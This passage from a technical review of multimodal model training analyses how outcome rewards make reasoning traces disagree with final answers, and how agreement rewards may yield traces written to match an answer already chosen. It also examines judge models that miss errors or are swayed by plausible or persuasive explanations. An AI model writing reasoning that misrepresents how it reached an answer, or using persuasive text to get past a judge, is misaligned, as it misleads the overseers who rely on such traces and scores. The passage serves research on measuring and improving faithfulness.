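| Same option after shuffling | VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% |

Agreement fell by three or four points. Human experts who read 50 responses per benchmark also found a drop, but of only three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU.

Shuffle consistency rose from a very low level. VideoMME has four options per question, so random guessing would match the first answer about a quarter of the time, twice as often as the model did before outcome rewards. Huang and colleagues explain that the example traces often end with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, C marks a different option, but the model apparently still chooses C. The model fails the shuffle test in this case, but its choice also suggests that the answer depended on the trace, or at least on one letter of it. A model that ignored its trace and worked out every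 answer afresh from the video would pass the test easily.

Maaz and colleagues read the conclusion off the trace alone. A language model receives the trace and the options, without the final answer, and extracts the option on which the trace settles. A separate prompt extracts the final answer, and the two either match or don't. "Think-answer consistency" is the share of correct answers that match. They tracked it through the training of their own model, also a 7B Qwen, and averaged over 11 video benchmarks:

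| Stage | Answer accuracy | Think-answer consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, no trace | 51.9% | – |
| Prompted to reason first | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Fine-tuned on example traces | 48.9% | 96.8% |
| Then trained on outcome rewards | 52.3% | 76.8% |

Fine-tuning on good examples almost eliminated disagreement between the trace and the answer, but outcome rewards brought much of it back. In four other open video models, the trace's conclusion matched the answer in 73.6% to 79.5% of correct answers, so it differed in roughly a fifth to a quarter of them.

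### How an outcome reward separates trace from answer

Suppose a question about the 3 × 4 × 5 box offers 48, 60 and 72 as options, and a model in training writes eight responses:

| Responses | Trace ends at | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 1 | 72 | 60 | 1 |
| 1 | 60 | 72 | 0 |
| 3 | 72 | 72 | 0 |

The usual training method compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

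$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Half of the responses are correct, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Every correct response gets a score of +1 and every wrong one gets −1. A positive score makes both the trace and the answer more likely.

For the response that ends at 72 and answers 60, training makes the model more likely to write a trace that ends at 72, and more likely to answer 60 after such a trace. The second effect directly teaches the model to disregard the conclusion of its trace. For the response that ends at 60 and answers 72, training makes the sound trace less likely, an undesirable effect, but also makes the model less likely to answer 72 after a trace that ends at 60.

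So an outcome reward favours disagreement when the trace is wrong and discourages it when the trace is right. The net effect depends on two probabilities. Let $p_t$ be the chance that the trace's conclusion is correct, and $p_d$ the chance that the model would be correct if it answered directly from the image and the question. A model that always follows its trace earns $p_t$ on average, and one that always ignores it earns $p_d$, so ignoring the trace earns more when $p_d > p_t$.

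A habit of picking a particular option can make $p_d$ high without lowering accuracy. In the volume questions described earlier, the correct option was always third, so a model could score 100% without the image. Training on such questions would reward picking the third option regardless of the trace. Huang and colleagues similarly blame preferences for certain option letters or positions, along with superficial cues in the image or text.

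The Qwen model that Maaz and colleagues trained seems to have been in this position. It answered 51.9% of questions correctly without a trace. After fine-tuning, its answers almost always matched its traces, but its accuracy was 48.9%. Outcome rewards then raised accuracy to 52.3%, just above the direct-answer level, while agreement between traces and answers fell by 20 points. Maaz and colleagues suspect that the model had returned to the shortcuts it used when answering directly.

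By their figures, Video-R1, another open video model, answers 26.8% of questions correctly on SciVideoBench, a hard set of scientific questions. The trace's conclusion matches the answer in 81.9% of all cases, but in only 62.7% of the cases where the answer is correct. So the model's answers are correct about 55% of the time when they differ from the trace's conclusion, and only about 21% of the time when they match it. On VideoMME, which is much easier for this model, answers are correct about 65% of the time either way. At least on the hard questions, Video-R1's answers drew on something more reliable than its written conclusions.

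Huang and colleagues describe Video-R1 very differently. On MMVU, they report correct reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4% of responses, and the reverse in only 2.5%. The figures from Maaz and colleagues imply that the trace and answer disagree in a similar share of responses, about 18%, but that the answer is correct in roughly half of them. The 18.4% is hard to believe. If it were right, Video-R1 could raise its accuracy on MMVU from 63% to about 79% by answering with what its traces conclude, and no model of its size in either paper gets above 69%. Huang and colleagues probably counted some incorrect traces as correct.

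In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia and colleagues tracked disagreement between traces and answers during training. With outcome rewards alone, their 7B model's accuracy on five image benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. Accuracy counting only correct answers that agreed with their traces went from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly all of the net gain therefore came from correct answers that disagreed with their traces. This stricter accuracy had peaked at 51.2% after 20 to 30 training steps, before disagreement rose sharply. Between steps 60 and 140, disagreement grew from 6% to 19% of all responses. A 3B model started with more disagreement than the 7B model, and disagreement increased in both.

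### Four groups of responses

*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses by whether the answer is correct and whether it is consistent with the trace, according to GPT-5. The table gives the share of responses in each category for a 7B Qwen model trained on outcome rewards alone, and for the same model trained with an additional reward for consistency. In PuzzleVQA, the model has to find the missing element in a visual pattern, and MathVision contains competition mathematics problems with figures.

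| Group | MathVision, outcome reward | MathVision, with CORA | PuzzleVQA, outcome reward | PuzzleVQA, with CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and correct | 9.1% | 15.5% | 62.6% | 73.6% |
| Consistent but wrong | 30.2% | 53.8% | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| Inconsistent but correct | 1.5% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 59.2% | 29.8% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

On PuzzleVQA, the outcome-trained model's answer was correct in 78% of the inconsistent responses. Cao and colleagues found that, across models and tasks, the answer was correct more often than the trace when the two differed.

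On MathVision, nearly 61% of the baseline's responses count as inconsistent here, but elsewhere in the paper the rate for the same model and benchmark is 15.8%. The lower figure covers only responses from which the judge could extract both a trace and an answer. Cao and colleagues count a missing conclusion as inconsistent, so the two figures are compatible if more than half of the responses lacked a trace or an answer. They capped responses at 512 tokens in the mathematics training, and many may have been cut off. The baseline's accuracy of about 11% also suggests this, because Jia and colleagues measured 24.8% for the same model without that training, even after excluding disagreements.

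If so, CORA's main effect on MathVision was to make more responses reach a conclusion. Most of the newly consistent responses were wrong, and the share of consistent responses with correct answers was 23% before CORA and 22% after.

These rates depend heavily on how inconsistency is defined. Jia and colleagues don't count a response as inconsistent if it has no valid answer. Maaz and colleagues instruct their extractor to always name an option, so a trace that reaches no conclusion still gets a letter, which may well differ from the answer. The highest rate in *CORA*, 100% inconsistency for a 2B model on PuzzleVQA, probably reflects traces that reach no conclusion. Cao and colleagues note that small models often write incomplete or empty traces.

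### Rewards for agreement

The most direct remedy is to add agreement to the reward. Huang and colleagues turn their shuffle test into a bonus. The model gets 1 for choosing the correct option both times, 0.9 for choosing it only once, and 0.3 for choosing the same wrong option twice. Compared with outcome rewards alone, this raised average accuracy on three video benchmarks from 61.5% to 63.7%. Agreement rose from 81.3% to 87.5% on MathVista, but only from 79.7% to 82.8% on MMVU, which is about its level before any outcome rewards.

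Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier on GPT-5's verdicts. It reads the question, the trace and the answer, and the reward is its estimated probability that the trace supports the answer. They standardise this reward separately from the one for correctness:

$$A_i = \alpha\,\frac{r_i^{\text{task}} - \mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}} + \beta\,\frac{r_i^{\text{cons}} - \mu_{\text{cons}}}{\sigma_{\text{cons}}}$$

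Late in training, the responses in a group are often all correct or all wrong but still differ in consistency. If the two rewards are added, consistency then dominates the comparison. When Cao and colleagues added them, inconsistency on PuzzleVQA was 0.6%, compared with 3.4% when the rewards were kept separate, but accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Replacing the classifier with GPT-4o-mini also reduced inconsistency on a benchmark of spatial questions, from 7.4% to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 78.2% to 75.3% and consistent but wrong responses became more common.

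Maaz and colleagues' main reward scores the timestamps in a trace, and it drops to zero if the trace and the answer disagree. A language model extracts claims like "at 01:45 the screen displays a figure" from the trace, and the reward is the share of these claims that come within two seconds of a similar claim in a reference trace. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 53.0% and think-answer consistency from 76.8% to 81.6%. Most of the gain in consistency came from withholding the reward when the trace and the answer disagreed.

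They also report that the timestamp reward raised a score for the traces' stated reliance on the video from 61.5 to 69.9. The 61.5 looks like a copying error, because the two sub-averages printed beside it give an overall average of about 68. The improvement was probably closer to two points than eight.

In another version, Maaz and colleagues dropped the gate and rewarded agreement directly. Think-answer consistency reached 98.4%, but accuracy fell to 49.3%, below the 51.9% the original model scored without writing a trace.

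### Rewards for good steps and correct perception

Other rewards target the quality of the trace and leave agreement to follow. Jia and colleagues compare the correct responses to a question with each other. A text-only judge ranks them by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. If $K$ responses are correct, one that ranks above $b$ others and ties with $c$ others gets

$$s = \frac{b + c/2}{K - 1}$$

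minus the group's average. If the judge puts A first, B and C level, and D last, the rewards are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. These come on top of the reward of 1 for a correct answer, so D still earns more than any wrong response. Accuracy reached 55.9%, or 54.7% after excluding disagreements. When the judge scored each response separately, the figures were 53.8% and 52.3%. Jia and colleagues attribute some of the difference to steadier verdicts, since the rewards varied 38% less between repeated runs when the judge ranked the responses together.

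They also tried a model that sees the image and marks each step as true or false. It kept disagreement from growing, but accuracy ended at 49.1%, no better than before training.

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, rewards specific steps. The researchers sample eight responses to each training question. If more than three are correct, a language model compares the correct ones and turns the steps they share into a rubric, with three or four criteria on average. This procedure yielded rubrics for 67% of the training questions. The reward combines the correctness of the answer with the share of criteria that the trace meets. It resembles Barrios and Jin's step-matching reward, except that the reference steps come from the trained model's own correct responses.

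*AutoRubric* also introduces "strict accuracy", the share of questions where the model's answer is correct and agrees with the trace. Like process-qualified accuracy, it is a joint rate, but it tests the reasoning much less strictly because a trace full of invalid steps still passes if it reaches the correct answer. The table gives some of the results, averaged over five benchmarks, for models that all build on the same 7B Qwen model.

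| Model | Answer accuracy | Strict accuracy | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 49.0% | 45.2% | 8% |
| Perception-R1 | 51.2% | 50.1% | 2% |
| Vision-G1 | 53.9% | 48.4% | 10% |
| VL-Rethinker | 54.2% | 49.2% | 9% |
| Outcome reward only | 53.8% | 47.1% | 12% |
| General judge, no rubrics | 53.1% | 49.4% | 7% |
| AutoRubric | 55.3% | 53.2% | 4% |

The ranking changes with the measure. VL-Rethinker beats Perception-R1 by three points on answer accuracy and trails it by one on strict accuracy.

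The researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand, 20 from each benchmark. The judge had caught more than 85% of the real disagreements, and more than 90% of those it flagged were real. At rates of 85% and 90%, false alarms and misses nearly cancel in the totals. For every 100 responses the judge flagged, 10 would be false alarms and it would have missed about 16 real disagreements, so the true total would be about 106. But disagreements are a minority of responses, so unless the sample deliberately included more of them, the recall figure is based on few cases.

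Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PaLMR*, reward grounding. Gemini writes a detailed description of each training image, and a text-only judge compares the model's response with a reference response in light of that description. The total reward is

$$R = S_{\text{vis}} \times (0.9\,S_{\text{ans}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{fmt}})$$

where $S_{\text{vis}}$ is 1 if the judge prefers the new response and 0 otherwise, $S_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, and $S_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for the right format. A correct answer earns nothing if the judge prefers the reference. However, the judge's instructions also mention helpfulness, depth and creativity, so a response can win for reasons other than accurate perception.

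On a 7B Qwen2.5 model, PaLMR averaged 63.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 62.1% for outcome rewards alone. The largest gain, 4.2 points, was on HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and hallucinations. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the average gain was only 0.1 points. Li and colleagues explain that the reference responses came from the older, weaker model, and the newer model beats them so easily that $S_{\text{vis}}$ is nearly always 1, leaving an ordinary outcome reward. They don't report how often traces and answers agree, so the effect on consistency is unknown.

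The next table compares each reward with outcome rewards alone. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of correct answers whose trace disagrees.

| Source | What earns the reward | Accuracy | Correct answers with a disagreeing trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Same correct option after shuffling | 61.5% → 63.7% | Not reported (20% → 17% of all MMVU answers) |
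| Cao and colleagues, PuzzleVQA | Classifier finds that the trace supports the answer | 75.5% → 76.4% | 17% → 4% |
| Maaz and colleagues, gate | Matching timestamps, if trace and answer agree | 52.3% → 53.0% | 23% → 18% |
| Maaz and colleagues, direct | Agreement, plus matching timestamps | 52.3% → 49.3% | 23% → 2% |
| *Prioritizing the Best* | High rank among correct responses | 53.6% → 55.9% | 12% → 2% |
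| *AutoRubric* | Steps shared by several correct responses | 53.8% → 55.3% | 12% → 4% |
| Li and colleagues | Judge prefers the response to a reference | 62.1% → 63.7% | Not reported |

The benchmarks and judges differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, ranking and rubrics achieved low disagreement along with higher accuracy, whereas accuracy fell three points when Maaz and colleagues rewarded agreement directly.

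### Better reasoning or matching text

A trace can agree with an answer because the model followed the trace, or because it wrote a trace that ends at the answer it was going to give anyway. The second is possible even though the trace comes first, because the model has the image and the question from the start.

With a bonus $b$ for agreement, the average rewards are:

| Behaviour | Average reward |
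|---|---|
| Ignore the trace and let it disagree | $p_d$ |
| Follow the trace | $p_t + b$ |
| Fit the trace to the direct answer | $p_d + b$ |

If the direct answer is more reliable than the trace, the model gets the most reward by fitting the trace to that answer. The agreement reward encourages real use of the trace only when writing out the steps gives better answers, as it may on long calculations. The questions where outcome rewards cause disagreement are therefore the ones where an agreement reward is most likely to produce a trace that matches the answer but wasn't used to reach it.

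CORA's results on PuzzleVQA look rather like this. The share of responses that were correct but inconsistent fell by 10 points and the share that were correct and consistent rose by 11, while accuracy rose by only one point. The model gave about as many correct answers as before, but more of the traces reached them. Better reasoning could also produce these changes, but it would probably have corrected more of the wrong answers too.

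In one example from *CORA*, the model must judge whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. Before training with the consistency reward, the trace concludes that the trailer is closer because the cone looks smaller and therefore farther away, but the model correctly answers that the cone is closer. After training, the trace still describes the cone as smaller but concludes that its "size and position suggest it is closer", which agrees with the answer. The trailer's position further back in the scene supports this conclusion, but the cone's smaller size does not.

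The drop in accuracy in *Video-R2* suggests the opposite. If the model had kept choosing its answers as before and only changed its traces to match, accuracy should have stayed near 52% under the direct reward for agreement. Instead it fell to 49.3%, close to the 48.9% of the fine-tuned model that nearly always followed its traces. Perhaps the reward made the answers depend on the traces, and accuracy fell because the traces were less reliable than the model's earlier way of choosing answers. Or the reward may just have distracted the model from learning to answer correctly, as Maaz and colleagues suggest.

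None of these six papers reports changing the trace after such training to see whether the answer changes to match, which would separate the two explanations. Huang and colleagues come closest with their shuffle test, in which their model's score on MMVU rose from 49.8% to 74.6%. But they had trained the model on that test, and a model that answers from the video alone would also pass it.

*AutoRubric* includes a partial check on whether the reasoning improved. At several points in training, GPT-4o rated 100 traces on MathVision for contradictions, calculation errors, unfounded steps and logical connection. The rubric-trained model's ratings rose gradually and stayed above those of the outcome-trained model, which were flat or fell slightly. This makes it less likely that the rubrics changed only the last line of the traces, but the check doesn't test whether the answers depend on the traces.

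## How far the judges that score reasoning can be trusted

Process-qualified accuracy, step scores and most agreement rates depend on a judge model. A judge can fail a sound trace, which makes a model's reasoning look worse than it is, or pass an unsound one, which makes it look better. Here $f$ is the share of sound traces that a judge fails, and $m$ is the share of unsound traces that it passes. Wu and colleagues report neither rate for the judge in DynaSolidGeo, but other researchers have tested judges on traces whose errors they already knew.

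### Judges compared with people

Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ProJudge*, tested judges on mistakes that models make naturally. Their benchmark, ProJudgeBench, has 400 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, from primary school to competition level. Each problem has five solutions written by models from a pool of ten multimodal models, plus one correct solution, for a total of 2,400 solutions. Six experts labelled all 50,118 steps as right or wrong and recorded the type and cause of each error. The judge gets the problem, the correct final answer and a solution, and must label the steps and errors in the same way.

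GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 85.1% of steps, InternVL2.5-38B on 78.9%, and two versions of Gemini 2.0 on about 72.5%. But only 21.6% of the steps are wrong, so a judge that called every step correct would score 78.4%. The two Gemini versions scored lower than that, so unless some of their output was unusable, they marked more correct steps as wrong than they caught wrong ones.

Judges were especially bad at recognising visual misreadings. GPT-4o correctly labelled 53% of reasoning errors but only 10% of visual misreadings, and the Gemini models correctly labelled 27 to 28% of misreadings. The judges may still have marked some of the other misreadings as errors of a different type.

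Fine-tuning on about 173,000 examples raised InternVL2.5-8B's score from 25.6% to 84.5% on step correctness and from 0% to 31% on naming visual misreadings. GPT-4o had inserted or labelled the errors in those examples, so the trained judges may miss the same kinds of errors that GPT-4o misses.

### Planted errors

Labelling natural errors takes a lot of expert time, so several benchmarks instead insert an error at a known place in a correct solution. To build PRMBench-V, Chan, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning*) had GPT-4o write solutions to visual questions. They removed the last step of each solution and kept the solution only if three models could all finish it correctly. GPT-4o then wrote nine faulty versions of each of the 907 remaining solutions, one per error type, and people checked the resulting 8,163 cases.

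A judge gets credit for a case only if it identifies every wrong step and no others. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, at 34%, and GPT-4o scored 27%. Newer judges would probably do better. A single surplus flag fails a case, so judges can recognise more faulty traces than these scores suggest. Most models had precision and recall of around 60%. The nine error types also include redundancy, which doesn't undermine an argument. Process-qualified accuracy requires less, since the judge only has to notice that something is seriously wrong.

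Both models handled cases that broke a rule of the subject better than cases with a misread image. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled 76% of the rule-breaking cases and 30% of the misread-image cases, while GPT-4o handled 58% and 20%.

*PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether judges can find the first wrong step in a solution. Its 1,044 visual puzzles come from an exercise book. OpenAI's o3 rewrote the printed solutions as numbered steps, then introduced an error at a random step and changed the later steps to fit. In one puzzle about fitting pieces together, the corrupted solution pairs up perpendicular edges.

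The best judge, Skywork-R1V3-38B, identified the step containing the error in 62.3% of cases, compared with 52.6% for GPT-5 and 47.9% for o3, which had written the errors. Models' ability to solve the puzzles correlated only moderately with their ability to locate errors (rank correlation 0.62). GPT-5 solved the most puzzles, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B was better at locating errors, at 57.0%.

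Qian and colleagues describe some typical mistakes that judges make in locating errors. If a solution reasons correctly and then picks the wrong option, judges often mark an earlier, valid step as the error. If it misses a small visual detail, they tend to mark a later step where the contradiction becomes obvious. These mistakes matter a great deal when researchers reward individual steps, but less for a pass-or-fail score, because the trace fails whichever step the judge marks.

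*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can classify the error in a trace as a visual misreading, misapplied knowledge, a misunderstood question or faulty reasoning. GPT-5 inserted one error into each trace, and experts cut about 10,000 candidates down to 1,997. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 23.5% for random choice and 76 to 90% for human experts. Adding "no error" as an option lowered its score to 61.4%, and Kimi K2.5's from 60.2% to 51.6%, evidently because the judges chose that option for some of the flawed traces.

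The models were also better at answering the original question when they had diagnosed the error correctly. A judge's mistakes may therefore cluster on hard questions, where the models it scores are also most likely to reason badly.

Every trace in PRISM-Bench and MMErroR contains an error, and so do all 8,163 cases in PRMBench-V. These benchmarks therefore can't measure how often a judge rejects a trace with no errors.

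### False alarms and missed gaps

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured both kinds of mistake, but their problems were all text-only mathematics. They took 450 solutions in which human labellers had approved every step and had a model rewrite one step in each so that it no longer followed. In one task, the judge reads the solution up to that step and decides whether the step follows. In the other, it reads the whole solution and either locates the error or reports that there is none. The judges also did both tasks on the original solutions.

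| Judge | Bad steps caught | Sound steps failed | Faulty solutions caught | Error located exactly | Sound solutions failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

When judging single steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors, but it also objected to nearly three in ten sound steps. When judging whole solutions, the three judges each found fault with 40 to 55% of the sound ones. The solutions have a median of 13 steps, which gives a judge many chances to object, and asking a judge to locate an error may encourage it to report one.

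DynaSolidGeo's judge gives an overall score, and it failed fewer than 2% of the right answers from each of the five Qwen3-VL models. The share of right answers that fail evidently depends on the task as well as the judge.

The same judges were too lenient about missing steps. Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. Their average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3. When GPT-4.1 was shown the original solution and which steps were missing, it gave an average of 2.2. DynaSolidGeo's rubric penalises jumps to the conclusion, but judges like these would probably miss many of them.

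In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) looked specifically at reasoning errors in responses with correct answers. They wrote programs that generate engineering problems in text and calculate every intermediate quantity. Fifteen experts labelled each step of 300 responses from five models. A program rechecked the arithmetic, and a judge model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, then assessed the steps the program hadn't flagged, with the correct solution for reference.

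Across all responses, 64% of the judge's flags were real errors, but in correct answers only 7 of 15 were. With so few flags, the true share for correct answers could be from about 25% to 70%. The judge and the arithmetic program together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts marked in correct answers.

A judge's flags are less reliable where errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces are unsound, and a judge flags 70% of those but also 5% of the sound ones. It flags 35 unsound traces and about 48 sound ones, so most of its flags are mistaken.

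Nearly all the errors behind correct answers in this study were calculation slips. To test whether judges catch conceptual errors, Gull and colleagues took 60 clean responses and misstated a rule or formula in each without changing any numbers. Four judges labelled at most about a third of these as errors. That is worrying for process-qualified accuracy, which should catch answers with the right numbers and the wrong justification.

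### Explanations that sound right

A judge that can see the image might still rely too much on the text. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the explanation while keeping the image, question and answer the same.

GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. It got 96 wrong, and none of these errors were planted. For each answer, it also wrote several explanations of 80 to 100 words: step-by-step reasoning produced with the answer, a plain justification written afterwards, and versions that used 41 persuasion techniques, such as expert endorsement and threats. Fourteen judges then decided whether each answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer. The table gives their average rejection rates.

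| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Adding an ordinary explanation to wrong answers lowered the rate at which judges rejected them by 13 to 14 points, about as much as deliberate persuasion did. With an explanation, judges also accepted 36 to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

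The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so they may simply have become more willing to say yes. Cai and colleagues separate this from a loss of ability with two measures from signal detection theory. Let $z$ convert a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, and let $R_w$ and $R_r$ be the shares of wrong and right answers that a judge rejects:

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\right]$$

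A higher $d'$ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower $c$ means it accepts answers more readily. For the average rates in the table, a plain justification lowers $c$ from about −0.46 to −0.84, while $d'$ stays close to 0.6. Cai and colleagues also found a clear drop in $c$ and no clear change in $d'$ when they analyzed each judge separately. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so it reflects little of this shift.

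Vague explanations about "key visual elements" made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and reasoning taken from another question made them much more likely to. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. But even on a separate set of 70 easy questions, which the judges could answer themselves 93% of the time, persuasive arguments reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

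Warnings in the prompt helped some models but not others. An instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

DynaSolidGeo avoids part of this problem because a program checks the answers. Cai and colleagues also asked the judges about answers, not about whether the explanations were sound. Still, all 14 judges received the image, and most became more likely to accept a claim that contradicted it. Giving a judge the image therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge will check the trace against it.

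### Family resemblance

DynaSolidGeo's Qwen judge may have favoured the Qwen3-VL models. Ai and colleagues found that InternVL judges were more accurate on solutions from other InternVL models. They suggest that related models understand each other's reasoning better, which is different from favouring it.

Gull and colleagues tested for favouritism more directly, using a panel of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leaving out the judge from the same family as the model being scored changed the score by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than leaving out another judge did. But each judge accepted 90 to 97% of the incorrect steps it judged, excluding one model's responses.

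Models may also be poor judges of their own answers. In the study by Cai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers and was also one of the 14 judges. Without explanations, it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any judge. It may just be lenient, since it also rejected few right answers. Or it may have misread the images the same way both times, and so approved its own mistakes without favoring its own writing.

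None of this settles whether the Qwen judge scored the Qwen models too leniently, but the choice of judge clearly matters. The 14 judges rejected between 18% and 67% of the same wrong answers. Judges can differ much less when the task is narrow. Gull and colleagues' judge was also given the correct values of particular intermediate quantities and had to decide whether a response reached them. Replacing that judge with Grok 4.6 changed each model's score by less than 0.02. Checking whether a trace and an answer reach the same conclusion is another narrow task, and *AutoRubric*'s judge did it well.

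### Correcting a failure share

If researchers know $f$ and $m$, they can estimate how many right answers really have unsound reasoning. Let $u$ be that share. The judge fails a share $1 - m$ of the unsound traces and a share $f$ of the sound ones, so the observed failure share is

$$r = (1 - m)\,u + f\,(1 - u)$$

Solving for $u$ gives

$$u = \frac{r - f}{1 - m - f}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure share on DynaSolidGeo was 15.2%. The table shows what this could mean under different illustrative error rates.

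| Sound traces failed ($f$) | Unsound traces passed ($m$) | True unsound share ($u$) | Failed traces that are really unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 16% | 72% |
| 10% | 30% | 9% | 40% |
| 5% | 50% | 23% | 75% |

With $f = 5\%$ and $m = 30\%$, the false alarms and misses nearly cancel, so the observed share is about right. If $f$ is 10% instead, the true share implied by the same observed share falls by almost half, and most of the traces the judge failed are sound.

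Measuring the error rates takes a fair amount of human labelling. If people checked 100 sound traces and found that the judge had failed five, the real $f$ could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. With $m$ at 30%, $u$ could then be anywhere from 10% to 21%. The labelled traces also need to resemble the ones being scored. Rates measured on planted errors in text-only mathematics may not apply to natural errors in solid geometry.

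Even without labels, the formula shows that $f$ can't be greater than $r$ if a judge is more likely to fail an unsound trace than a sound one. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had a failure share of only 0.2%, so the judge must have failed almost none of its sound traces. The share of unsound traces that the judge passed is unknown. Assuming no false alarms, the true share of unsound traces would be 0.4% if the judge passed half of them, and nearly 7% if it passed 97%.

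Comparisons between models are safer if the judge's error rates are the same for each. The observed gap is then the true gap multiplied by $1 - m - f$, so the ranking is right but the differences look too small. If the rates vary, the judge can show a gap where none exists. Suppose that 10% of the right answers from each of two models have unsound reasoning. The judge is lenient with one model's long solutions ($f = 1\%$, $m = 50\%$) and stricter with the other's brief ones ($f = 10\%$, $m = 30\%$). The observed failure shares are then 5.9% and 16%.

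Chan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to individual traces. From labelled examples, they estimate how often a judge gives a score $s$ to traces with and without a particular type of error. If $\pi$ is the share of traces with that error, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a trace is free of it:

$$P(\text{no error} \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid \text{no error})\,(1 - \pi)}{P(s \mid \text{no error})\,(1 - \pi) + P(s \mid \text{error})\,\pi}$$

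They multiply these probabilities across the error types and choose the solution with the highest product. This improved the accuracy of the chosen answers by up to 4.8 points over averaging the judge's scores.

### Checking the image before the logic

These corrections do not change the judge, so it remains weak at spotting misread images. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proposes explicit visual premise verification, which checks a trace's claims about the image separately from its logic.

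The model being scored must state, for each step, which visual fact the step relies on, if any. A second model, the extractor, reads the image and the question but not the solution, and lists the lengths, relations and shapes it finds. A matching procedure then gives each of the $M$ visual claims a support score $p_j$ from 0 to 1. These combine into a reliability score for the whole solution:

$$\rho = \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(\epsilon + p_j)\right)$$

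Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The score is roughly a geometric mean, so one unsupported claim pulls it down sharply. A judge scores each step from −1 to 1 as usual, and the method multiplies the scores of the steps that rely on the image by

$$\alpha(\rho) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\rho - \tau)}}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $\beta$ controls how abruptly the factor changes around it.

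If a trace reads the box's edges as 3, 4 and 6 instead of 3, 4 and 5, two claims have full support and one has none. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\rho$ is about 0.22. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 10, the factor is about 0.06, so a step the judge scored 0.9 drops to 0.05. The later multiplication, 3 × 4 × 6 = 72, keeps its score if the model lists no visual fact for it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on VisualProcessBench, a set of multimodal solutions with labelled steps. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct steps and wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. All six existing judges improved overall:

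| Judge | Alone | With visual premise verification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 58.5 | 65.5 |

Most of the gains are modest, and it isn't clear that the reliability factor produced them. The factor is always positive, so it can't change a verdict if a step passes whenever its score is above zero. The judges in this test also received the extractor's list of facts as evidence, which could have improved their verdicts directly. The factor should matter more when researchers rank whole solutions, because the size of each score then counts.

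It probably helps that the extractor works without seeing the solution. In another experiment by Cai and colleagues, judges checked answers about objects in photographs. They rejected 73.0% of wrong answers shown alone and 57.5% of those shown with a plain justification. When a red box also marked the object that the wrong answer named, they rejected only 50.3%. Visual evidence chosen to fit a wrong answer can evidently make a judge less likely to reject it.

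The method can't check a visual claim that the model leaves off its list, and it will accept a misreading if the extractor makes the same mistake. Wang and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the extracted facts, and performance fell steadily as the corruption increased.

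## Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

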